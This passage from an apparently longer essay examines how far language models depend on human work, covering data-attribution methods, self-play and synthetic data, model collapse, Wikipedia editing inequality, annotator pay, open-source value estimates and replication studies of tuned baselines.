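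Even a comparison with the modern twin can't isolate the value of later ideas. Talkie would score poorly on a test about computers because it lacks the facts, however well it reasons. Historical text is also scarce. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports 54 billion and 80 billion tokens for two similar projects, compared with the 5.5 trillion used for the larger Olmo 3. Talkie-lm also used a language model as a judge to teach the chat version to follow instructions. If the judge was a modern model, people who wrote long after 1930 indirectly influenced the chat version.

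### Tracing an answer to documents

Removing single documents and retraining each time would require millions of training runs. Influence functions try to estimate the results from one finished model. They assume that training has brought the parameters to a point where the average error on the corpus is as low as it can get nearby. If document z counted slightly more in that average, the lowest point would shift, and the error on a question q would change in proportion to

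influence of z on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is prediction error. The gradient ∇L(z) gives, for each parameter, how much the error on z changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, describes how the error surface curves. The calculation uses H to convert the document's gradient into the direction the parameters would move, then shows whether that movement would raise or lower the error on the question. A negative result means the document helps. H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers use approximations.

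Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type, and they often showed a method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope.

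If this is right, credit for a fact can go to a fairly small number of writers, while credit for a way of reasoning is spread over everyone who demonstrated it. However, the sample was only a small part of the pretraining data, and the problems were much simpler than those leading models now solve.

The rankings are also estimates. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that influence functions match the results of retraining fairly well in shallow networks but often badly in deep ones. To explain this, Juhan Bae and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in a large network the formula comes closer to predicting the effect of training the finished model further with one document's weight changed, while keeping its predictions close to the old ones. This differs from training a new model without the document. Ruis and colleagues did not repeat pretraining for either of their models without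 the highest-ranked documents, so the causal claim remains unconfirmed at that scale.

In-run Data Shapley, introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), keeps accounts while the model trains. Ordinary Data Shapley needs a new model for each combination of documents. The in-run version treats each training step as a small game in which the documents in that batch are the players and the reduction in error on some chosen test text is the prize. In the simplest version, each document's share of a step depends on whether its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for the test text v. The shares are then added up over the steps t in which the document appeared:

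value of z = Σₜ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(v) · ∇Lₜ(z)

The factor η is the size of the step. Suppose it is 0.001, and the products for two documents in a batch are 40 and −10. The first document lowers the error by 0.04, the second raises it by 0.01, and together they lower it by 0.03. Over a very small step the effects add up, so the order in which documents join doesn't matter and there is no need to average over orders. The values of all documents add up to the total improvement during training, apart from approximation error.

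This method describes one training run and doesn't predict what another run would lose if data were removed. If a corpus contains the same explanation on 500 websites, all 500 copies may receive credit, although removing any one of them would change nothing. Credit also depends on the test text, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes must be available before training starts. A developer that discovers an unexpected ability after training can't use the method to find out who contributed to it without training the model again.

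### Learning without human examples

The board game Go provides the clearest case of a program that did better without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and trained without any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting what people would play, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

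Removing the human games therefore did not weaken the final program, provided that DeepMind could pay for the computing. People still supplied the rules, the network and the search procedure. The rules were especially valuable because they give every finished game a winner, so even two programs that move at random produce a result to learn from.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies self-play to a language model. The model invents three kinds of tasks about short computer programs: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program and rejects it if it is invalid or unsafe, or if its results vary between runs. The model then tries to solve the tasks, and the interpreter checks its answers. The model also earns a reward for proposing tasks that it solves sometimes but not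 always, which keeps them at a useful level of difficulty.

The method uses no human-written problems or solutions, but its algorithm requires a pretrained base model. A model with random parameters would almost never write a valid program, so it would have nothing to learn from. The base model can propose programs because it was trained on a great deal of human-written code. The "zero" therefore refers to only one stage of training, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without any human examples of play.

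### Text written by other models

In the classic form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible answer. These contain more information than a single correct answer because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. DistilBERT learned this way from BERT. Training it took little compute, but that doesn't reduce its dependence on the text used to train BERT.

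Distillation probably does not fully explain the rapid gains in efficiency. Epoch AI notes that some estimates designed to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, tests the limits of training on synthetic text. It describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The corpus is about a thousand times as long as its seed passages, which contain about 80 million tokens. One model writes questions about a passage, and another writes an answer with a line of reasoning. The pipeline varies the type of question, the difficulty, the language and the kind of user, because a model soon repeats a few patterns if these aren't specified. One question in five calls for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that a model trained on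 the corpus doesn't learn to answer everything with confidence.

The researchers trained three identical 600-million-parameter models, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models needed a short second stage of training to learn the test format. The SYNTH model then scored 16–17 points higher than both on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points higher on open-ended ones. Part of this lead may come from practice, because the SYNTH model was trained on questions and answers throughout, while the second stage added only about 0.2% to the compute used for the other two. The SYNTH model scored well below Qwen3-0.6B on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of seed articles.

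Wikipedia was the weaker training text here, so most of the gain came from turning its articles into exercises. The models that did the conversion had learned how to do it from other people's text. The model that wrote the questions is a version of Google's Gemma 3, and both auxiliary models were first trained on examples from a leading commercial model. Wikipedia's volunteers also did some of the selection, since most of the seed articles come from their list of 50,000 "vital" articles.

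| Method | What the model learns from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Games against itself | The rules and scoring of Go, the network, the search procedure |
| *Absolute Zero* | Programming tasks that it invents | A pretrained base model, the three kinds of task, a Python interpreter, the rule for rewards |
| DistilBERT | The predictions of BERT | The text that taught BERT, the design of both models |
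| SYNTH | Exercises that other models wrote | Wikipedia articles, a list of important topics, the text behind the other models, the types of exercise |

### Training on a model's own output

Models can write training text for later models, but repeating this process can degrade them, a problem called model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real text, and rare content disappeared first.

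When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare information can disappear by chance alone. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and that a model which has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the next model never learns about the disease and can't pass the information on. Each generation loses more information, and later generations don't recover it.

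The experiment gave the later models little or no original text. In one version, Shumailov's team kept 10% of it, and the decline was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding to it. For a simple linear model, they proved that if e is the error of the first model, replacement leads after n generations to an error of

n × e

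while accumulation keeps the error at or below

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, this is 10e for replacement and at most 1.55e for accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64e, however long the process continues. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

Collapse is therefore a risk when developers discard the human text, not an inevitable result of using synthetic data. *It's All Training* relies on the same idea, since every exercise about a fact starts from a Wikipedia passage rather than the previous model's output. But these experiments reused old human text, so they show that models continue to benefit from an archive of human writing, not that people must keep adding to it. New writing would matter for other reasons, such as reporting new events.

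### Whether experience can replace human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is entering an "era of experience". They think imitation can bring a system close to human ability but not far beyond it, and that the supply of good human data is running out. They expect systems to learn mainly by acting and observing the results. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs.

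Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay about whether a shortage of data would stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI research. The essay introduces a "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can easily obtain from experts or from things experts have built. Filtering and expert demonstrations only bring data up to this level. Developers can go further because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A specialist can set a problem that she could not solve herself and verify the solution, producing training data better than any person could have written. Developers could also run a model on a task for a long time and then train it on the result.

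Forethought acknowledges that synthetic data is often less effective than human data, and that with current methods purely synthetic training often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text. It also notes that models learn about an idea such as the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invented something equally important, no such material would exist, and the system would have to write it. Forethought expects these problems to slow progress but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it took.

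However, one can argue that such methods still depend on people indirectly. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs outnumber the human ones by a thousand to one, and SYNTH's tokens outnumber its seeds by the same ratio, but in both cases the machine-made material was derived from the human material.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different things. Silver, Sutton and Forethought mostly forecast whether future progress will need more human data. The objection is about where present abilities came from, and it would remain true even if people stopped writing. That doesn't mean every later gain can be credited to the original writers. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level without them. A system can therefore depend on human examples historically even though another route would have led to the same ability.

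For language models, nobody has found such a route. The best evidence would come from giving the same self-generated practice to several base models trained on different amounts of human text. If the models trained on less text caught up, practice would be replacing the text they had missed. If the gap stayed the same or widened, the models would still depend on human text, even though the practice data contained none.

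## Records of the people who wrote, labelled and coded

Language models still depend on human text, and some websites, employers and software projects kept records of how much each person contributed. Those records are the most direct evidence of how many people an AI system draws on, but they cover contributors very unevenly. Wikipedia stores every change to every article, along with the account or network address it came from, but nobody knows how many people wrote the pages in a web crawl.

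### Where the text comes from

Much of the training text comes through Common Crawl, whose snapshots supplied three quarters of Olmo 3's corpus. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl's archive at over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, and estimates that it holds more than 100 trillion tokens. Most language models train on between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. The page count overstates the amount of distinct writing because the web contains many copies, as Ai2 found when it removed duplicates for Olmo 3.

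Newer documented corpora often combine older ones. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens from four public collections, with roughly 80% of the tokens coming from the web. Two collections are selections of web pages, one is openly licensed program code, and one combines scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The developers set each collection's share by its size on disk, so the proportions reflect how much text it had rather than how useful anyone thought it was. They also left in near-duplicates that appear in both web collections, so some authors' work counts twice.

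*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained on a longer list of sources. Most of its data came from datasets that Nvidia had released, with additions from Ai2's corpus, several German collections, machine-translated text and one commercially licensed archive. The developers promise an exact account of how much came from each source, but readers could use it to trace the text only to other people's datasets, from there to a crawl, and very rarely to a person. The openly licensed corpus of Kandpal and colleagues includes transcripts of recorded speech, so some contributors did not write anything.

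Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, but developers have often given it more weight than its size alone would. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI had about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or 0.6% of the text available, but drew 3% of the training examples from it. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but less than half of the filtered web crawl. Ettinger and colleagues instead keep small but valuable sources for midtraining, because they may make little difference among trillions of other tokens.

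### Wikipedia's one percent

Wikipedia's records show who did the work in more detail than almost any other source of training text. VICE's *Nearly All of Wikipedia Is Written By Just 1 Percent* reports that 1% of editors produced 77% of the site's content in its first ten years, though the figure is often misquoted as a share of edits. The research behind it is in Matei and Britt's book *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (2017), which draws on about 250 million edits from 2001 to 2010. Purdue University, Matei's employer, rounds the share to about 80% in its announcement, *Wikipedia's 1%* (2017).

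The difference between edits and content matters because an edit can be anything from a moved comma to a new article. In *Pareto’s 80/20 law and social differentiation*, an earlier analysis of the same period, Matei and Bruno (2015) measured effort as the amount of text an editor added, adjusted for deletions and changes. On that measure, the top 1% produced 40% of the content, about half the later figure. The gap might come from a different weighting of deletions or a different period for picking the top 1%, but either way the inequality looks less certain than a single percentage suggests. In *Social-collaborative determinants of content quality in online knowledge production systems*, Matei, Abu Jabal and Bertino (2018) say only that the top 1% "may be responsible for about 80%" of editorial activity.

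Reagle's *The elites and bourgeoisie* collects some early results on how Wikipedia's edits were divided among its editors. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in 2005 that 2.5% of logged-in users made half of all edits by logged-in users. Felipe Ortega and Jesus Gonzalez-Barahona found in 2007 that about 90% of active editors together made less than 10% of contributions. But Aniket Kittur and colleagues found that administrators' share of edits fell from about half in 2003 to a tenth in 2006. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, weighted each word by how often people viewed it. By that measure, 0.1% of editors, about 4,200 people, supplied 44% of what readers saw.

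| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wales, 2005 | Edits by logged-in users | 2.5% of users made half |
| Ortega and Gonzalez-Barahona, 2007 | Contributions by active editors | 90% of editors made under 10% |
| Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2007 | Words, weighted by views | 0.1% of editors supplied 44% |
| Matei and Bruno, 2015 | Text added, adjusted for deletions and changes | 1% of editors supplied 40% |
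| Matei and Britt, 2017 | Content, 2001–2010 | 1% of editors supplied 77–80% |

All of these point to a very unequal distribution of contributions, which seems to be normal for such projects once they grow. *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (2016) compares Wikimedia projects using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and 1 if one person does everything. The coefficient rises with the number of edits a project has received. Some accounts are programs, however. One called Lsjbot created most of the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia without a person typing the text.

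Matei and Bruno count 21 million contributors over the ten years the study covered, and 1% of them would be 210,000 people. VICE instead applied the 1% to the roughly 132,000 registered editors active in a month, and concluded that about 1,300 people write over three quarters of new articles. The membership of the top group also changed quickly. VICE reported that about 40% left every five weeks, while Inverse reported that only 40% stayed from one month to the next. The two outlets may have understood Matei differently, but by either account many more people passed through the group than belonged to it at any one time.

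Concentration may even improve the articles. Matei and colleagues compared changes in inequality with changes in quality over time. The quality of Wikipedia articles, as scored by a machine-learning program, rose as the work became more concentrated. They also studied Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where 2.9 million users had made 82.6 million posts by July 2016. Quality there, measured by users' votes on posts, was highest at a middling level of inequality. These are correlations, and a site could show the same pattern for other reasons, such as attracting better contributors. But they suggest that a core group can help by checking and organizing other people's additions. Very active Wikipedia editors do much of this upkeep, restructuring and reformatting text that somebody else wrote.

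### Paid annotators and experts

Fei-Fei Li's team began building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2007. The team took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton University, and used search engines to find candidate pictures for each noun. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then checked whether each picture showed the right thing. Li said in a 2015 talk that almost 50,000 workers in 167 countries had sorted nearly a billion candidates. That count does not include the people who took the photographs. The classifier AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million of the resulting images.

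The evidence on pay is better for Mechanical Turk as a whole than for ImageNet. Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018) logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers. Median earnings were about $2 an hour after counting unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that the customer rejected. Only 4% of the workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

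InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose methods led to ChatGPT, involved far fewer people. Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank models' answers. The training sets contained about 13,000 prompts for the example answers and 33,000 for the rankings. Judges then preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most of the judges came from the same pool of contractors, but others who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. On this measure, the work of a few dozen people improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in parameters did, though it worked by changing how the model used what it had already learned from other people's text.

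Labelling could be unpleasant and badly paid. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter. OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Shares of credit based on spending would therefore differ greatly from shares based on wages.

By 2025, supplying human data had become a large industry. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at its rival Scale AI. Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Demand had partly moved from crowd workers to specialists. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and bankers by the hour, claimed in October 2025 that it had over 30,000 contractors and paid them a total of more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more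 than $85 an hour. If accurate, these figures imply about 17,600 hours of work a day, or 35 minutes per contractor. A minority of contractors probably did most of the work on any given day, as a minority of editors does on Wikipedia.

Companies also began to buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. An environment might contain a copy of an online shop, a set of tasks such as processing a refund, and a program that checks whether the model did them properly. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A worker may write only a few pages of instructions and code for an environment, but the model can practise on them thousands of times. The number of documents a person produced is therefore an even worse measure of their contribution here than it is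 for web pages.

The high fees paid to specialists are not typical of the industry. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The respondents were not a random sample, and both organizations campaign for better conditions, so the result may not hold for the whole workforce. Pay also varied for identical work, so differences in pay may not reflect differences in how much workers improved a model. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rated AI answers for Google, paid its own specialist raters $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other agencies received $18 to $22.

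Experts also write the tests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that Long Phan and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote its 2,500 questions. Contributors first tested each question on several leading models, and reviewers considered it only if the models did badly. The organizers paid $5,000 each for the 50 best questions and $500 each for the next 500, and offered co-authorship to everyone whose question they accepted. FutureHouse, a research organization, later estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence.

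These experts helped measure a capability but did not directly contribute to it, since developers are not supposed to train on the questions. But if a test influences which methods and models developers keep, the people who wrote it still affect later systems, and no record of training data would include them.

People who use AI systems supply unpaid judgements. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that programmers who work with commercial coding assistants produce valuable annotations when they correct a mistake, explain what they want or accept a piece of code. The assistant's company can record all of this. The paper argues for publicly funded AI and does not measure how much models improve as a result of these annotations. Users' contribution is probably the hardest to count from outside, because only the companies have the logs.

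### What open-source software would cost to replace

Open-source software is software whose code anyone can read, change and share. AI developers use a great deal of it, and economists have tried to estimate its total value. The best-known attempt is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Its abstract, which Willison (2024) quotes, puts the value of widely used packages at $4.15 billion on the "supply side" and $8.8 trillion on the "demand side".

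Both start from the cost of writing each package again. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou counted lines of code and converted them into working time with COCOMO II, a standard model for estimating software costs. With average settings, it is approximately

person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.1

The exponent is above 1 because large programs take more coordination. A package of 10,000 lines would take about 37 person-months, and one of 100,000 lines would take about 466. Multiplying the person-months by a programmer's monthly wage gives the replacement cost. At $5,000 a month, the smaller package would cost about $185,000.

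The supply-side value adds up these costs, counting each package once. The demand-side value counts a package again for every firm that uses it, which The Decoder describes as the cost if every company had to do its own rewrite. If 2,000 firms used the smaller package, it would add $185,000 to the first total and $370 million to the second. Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion gives about 2,100, the average number of firms using a package, weighted by the package's cost. The demand-side total ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on whose wages one assumes, according to *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a summary of the research.

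According to the abstract, firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. "3.5 times as much" would be clearer, since firms spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020 and adding $8.8 trillion brings the total to $12.2 trillion, roughly 3.6 times the original amount.

*Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* accepts the supply-side estimate for what it measures but disputes the assumption that every firm would rebuild everything it uses. The objection is strong because, if a free database disappeared, one company could write a replacement and sell it to the others, or several could share the cost. The total, before the sellers' profits, would then be much closer to $4.15 billion than to $8.8 trillion. Each figure is a loss on substitution, as defined earlier for contributors to an AI system, and they differ because they assume different substitutes.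 Neither measures what people gain from using the software, which could exceed the cost of replacing it.

The same research attributes 96% of the demand-side value to 5% of open-source developers, about 3,000 people. They also account for 93% of the supply-side value, so the concentration does not come only from a few widely used packages. The blog summary describes them as 5% of all programmers in the world, which can't be right, because the world would then have only 60,000 programmers. *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* (Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues, 2022) reports that GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, had over 80 million users by 2022. It also reports that there is no standard method for measuring the scope and impact of open-source software.

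Another limitation is that the 3,000 developers behind most of the estimated value are not necessarily the people whose code matters most to AI. According to The Decoder, the usage data come from a census of open-source code inside companies' products and from BuiltWith, a service that detects what websites run. A library that displays menus on a million shop pages could score far higher than one that a dozen laboratories use to train their largest models.

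### Who writes the training frameworks

Ai2's training code runs on the framework PyTorch. Cailean Osborne and colleagues studied PyTorch's development history up to 2022, when Meta donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. They also studied Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for working with language models. In all three, the company running the project wrote about 80% of the commits (saved sets of changes), and other companies wrote about 20%.

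That split compares companies with one another, so it doesn't show the volunteers' share. Volunteers are also hard to separate from staff. An employee may submit work from a private email address, and a student may start as a volunteer and then get a job at the company. Tan and colleagues note that what looks like a spontaneous gift economy often depends on employment, sponsorship and subsidies. An employer may pay for all the time a programmer spends on code that the public gets for free.

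Who does the work also depends on who controls the project. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle found that Meta contributed less to PyTorch after donating it, while outside companies, especially chip makers, contributed more. Chip makers have a reason to help, because they sell fewer chips if PyTorch runs badly on them. PyTorch is thus collective work, but it depends on several organizations with different aims rather than on a crowd of unpaid enthusiasts.

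### Fourteen open model projects

Language models themselves can have many contributors. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that release models. The organizations range from Meta and Ai2 to the National Library of Norway and Masakhane, a grassroots group. The researchers asked where people collaborate, why they join and who makes decisions.

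The researchers found that people collaborated on data, software, evaluation, computing power and community work as well as on the models. In the early stages, a small team usually chose the design and ran the training. More people took part after release, when outsiders could adapt the model, test it or report problems. Their reasons included making AI more widely accessible, supporting open science and improving coverage of neglected languages.

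Credit for a model's abilities depends partly on when people contributed. Someone who adapts a model after its release contributes to the adapted version, and perhaps to the next generation through feedback, but can't have contributed to the original model's abilities. A project may therefore truthfully advertise thousands of participants even though a few employees did all the work that determined how well its base model performs.

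The best-known exception is BigScience, in which over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organizations built BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022. The project still needed Hugging Face to coordinate it and a French public supercomputer to train the model. A large group can share the work of choosing texts or writing tests much more easily than the decisions in a single expensive training run.

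Linåker and colleagues chose established projects that already involved open collaboration, so their results cannot show how common such collaboration is. They started from models on Hugging Face's website, and one of the researchers works for the company. They also define collaboration broadly enough to include people who reuse published work without contacting its makers. Almost every AI model is collaborative by that definition, but direct cooperation is much rarer. Earlier research that they cite found that 1% of the models on the website receive 99% of the downloads.

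### Why counts do not measure capability

An editor who fixes the formatting of 900 articles has a higher edit count than someone who adds one paragraph about a rare disease, but a language model may learn a new fact only from the paragraph. The tracing experiments by Ruis and colleagues are consistent with this, since answers to different factual questions depended on mostly different documents. The paragraph could also be worthless to the model if 50 medical websites already contain the same information, and no one could tell that from the editing record.

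Weighting words by views gets closer to their value to people, but views don't directly determine how often a model trains on a page. *OPEN-1B* describes a training run that used no document more than once. Within a given collection, a page with a million visitors therefore had the same chance of selection as a page with ten, unless the popular page had more copies elsewhere. Popularity can still matter indirectly, for example when developers choose pages that Reddit users voted for.

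Hours of work have a similar weakness as a measure of contribution. In the Norwegian experiments, fewer than 5,000 instructions improved a model slightly more than tens of billions of additional words did, although the words must have taken far longer to write.

Replacement cost is most clearly wrong for ideas. The code for an optimizer can fit in a hundred lines, or about a week of a programmer's time by the COCOMO formula. In ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, replacing the optimizer AdamW with an older one raised the compute needed by two thirds, which could cost millions of dollars for a large training run. The formula estimates the cost of writing a known program again and leaves out the cost of discovering what to write, including failed attempts.

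Even when a small core of contributors does most of the work, some people outside it may still be needed. The most active Wikipedians could write most of the text while relying on occasional contributors for local knowledge, corrections and new topics. But a thousand casual editors might together add little that a model could not learn elsewhere, so a large number of participants does not establish that a capability is collective in any strong sense.

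Wikipedia's edit histories would allow a more direct test. Researchers could trace each surviving passage to the account that added it, then train three models: one without the text from the top 1% of editors, one without an equal amount from everyone else, and one without an equal amount chosen at random. If all three performed equally well, who wrote the text would matter less than how much of it there was. If the second model did worst, the editing figures would have understated the occasional editors' contribution. The tests would have to include obscure facts, because the models could learn common ones from other websites.

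Even this would measure only the loss from removing existing text. If the most active editors had never joined Wikipedia, other people would probably have written many of the same articles, and edit histories cannot show how many.

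## Replications that measure the effect of selecting what works

Counts of writers, annotators and programmers leave out most of the experiments behind an AI system, because developers keep only a few of the things they try. For example, Ai2 tried many corpus mixes on small models but used only one in Olmo 3. Trying many variants and keeping those that score best is called selection. A team can do it in a week, a field does it over years as researchers publish some methods and adopt a few of them, and some programs now do it automatically.

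Selecting what works can produce real improvement even when nobody understands why it works. It can also make progress look larger than it is, since a variant may score highest by luck or because its inventor tuned it more carefully than the alternatives. Replication studies repeat the comparisons under more equal conditions to measure how much of the gain remains.

### The best of 100 variants

Suppose a team tests 100 equally good variants of a model, and each score includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 scores will on average be 2.5 points too high. On a retest, the winner will on average do no better than the other 99. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

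Now suppose the variants' true quality also varies, again with a standard deviation of one point. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and the best one leads the average by 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5 points. The part of this lead that survives a new test is on average

real lead = observed lead × q² / (q² + e²)

where q and e are the standard deviations of true quality and random error. Here they are equal, so half the lead is real, or about 1.8 points. The winner's score will drop on the second test, but the team still has a model 1.8 points better than one picked at random.

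| Variants | Spread in true quality | Runs of each variant | Observed lead of the best | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 point | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 1 point | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Testing ten times as many variants adds only half a point of real quality. Testing 25 variants four times each takes as many runs as testing 100 variants once each, and yields the same real lead but a much smaller apparent one. Two teams can therefore make the same progress but report very different gains.

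Retesting can show that a method's lead came from luck, but not that it came from tuning the method more than the one it was compared with. Suppose two methods are equally good, and that changing settings such as the learning rate moves the true score with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who tries 100 settings for the new method and one for the old will find that the new method leads by about 2.5 points, even if the scores contain no random error. The lead will hold up in any number of new tests because the chosen settings really are better. Only someone who tunes the old method equally hard will discover that the lead comes from the settings and not the method.

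### Older methods with equal tuning

In 2017, several new designs seemed to have overtaken the LSTM, then the usual architecture for language models. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave the same automated tuning to the LSTM and two of its rivals, the recurrent highway network and a design called NAS that Zoph and Le had found by computer search. The scores below are perplexities on Penn Treebank. Perplexity expresses prediction error as the number of equally likely words that would produce the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

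| Architecture | Earlier published result (24 to 28 million parameters) | After equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved the old design by more than 10 points and moved it from last place to first. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters reached 59.6. Merity and colleagues, working in parallel, got an LSTM down to 57.3, so the result does not depend on one team's software. On a third dataset, Enwik8, Melis and colleagues did not quite match the best published score, probably because they trained for about a tenth as long.

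They also checked how much of their result was luck. Retraining the winning models from different random starting points changed perplexity by about 0.4. The best result from tuning was only about one standard deviation better than the average of these repeats. If the roughly 1,500 trials in the search had differed only by luck, the best would have been more than three standard deviations better. Most of the gain from tuning therefore came from the settings, not luck, and was available to all the designs.

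This meant that published scores could not distinguish a better architecture from a better-tuned one. Architecture could still matter, since the transformer, which appeared in the same year, was far more efficient than the LSTM in Gundlach's later experiments.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found the same problem in metric learning, which trains programs to judge how similar two pictures are. Papers typically claimed to have improved on the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006, by more than 100%. They tested 13 rules and an extra version of one of them, giving each 50 rounds of automated tuning and ten final training runs. They measured how often the picture a program judged most similar to a given one showed the same kind of thing. On photographs of birds, the 2006 rule came first with 68.1%. It scored 81.8% on cars and 73.1% on shop products,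 where the best newer rules scored 85.5% and 76.2%.

Many papers had copied low scores for the old rules from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available pairs of pictures. Others changed the underlying network. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods built on GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on the birds and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. So part of the advance that the paper credited to a new training rule probably came from a network that other researchers had designed and trained on ImageNet. Most papers also tuned their methods on the test pictures themselves, so luck could raise their scores.

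### Changes to the transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer. They built all of them in one codebase, trained models, most with about 223 million parameters, and measured performance on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

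The last group suggests that the other changes may have failed because the team built them wrongly. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. The changes may also have failed for lack of tuning, since the team used the same settings for every one. The team tested this by trying 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best still had a prediction error of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary transformer.

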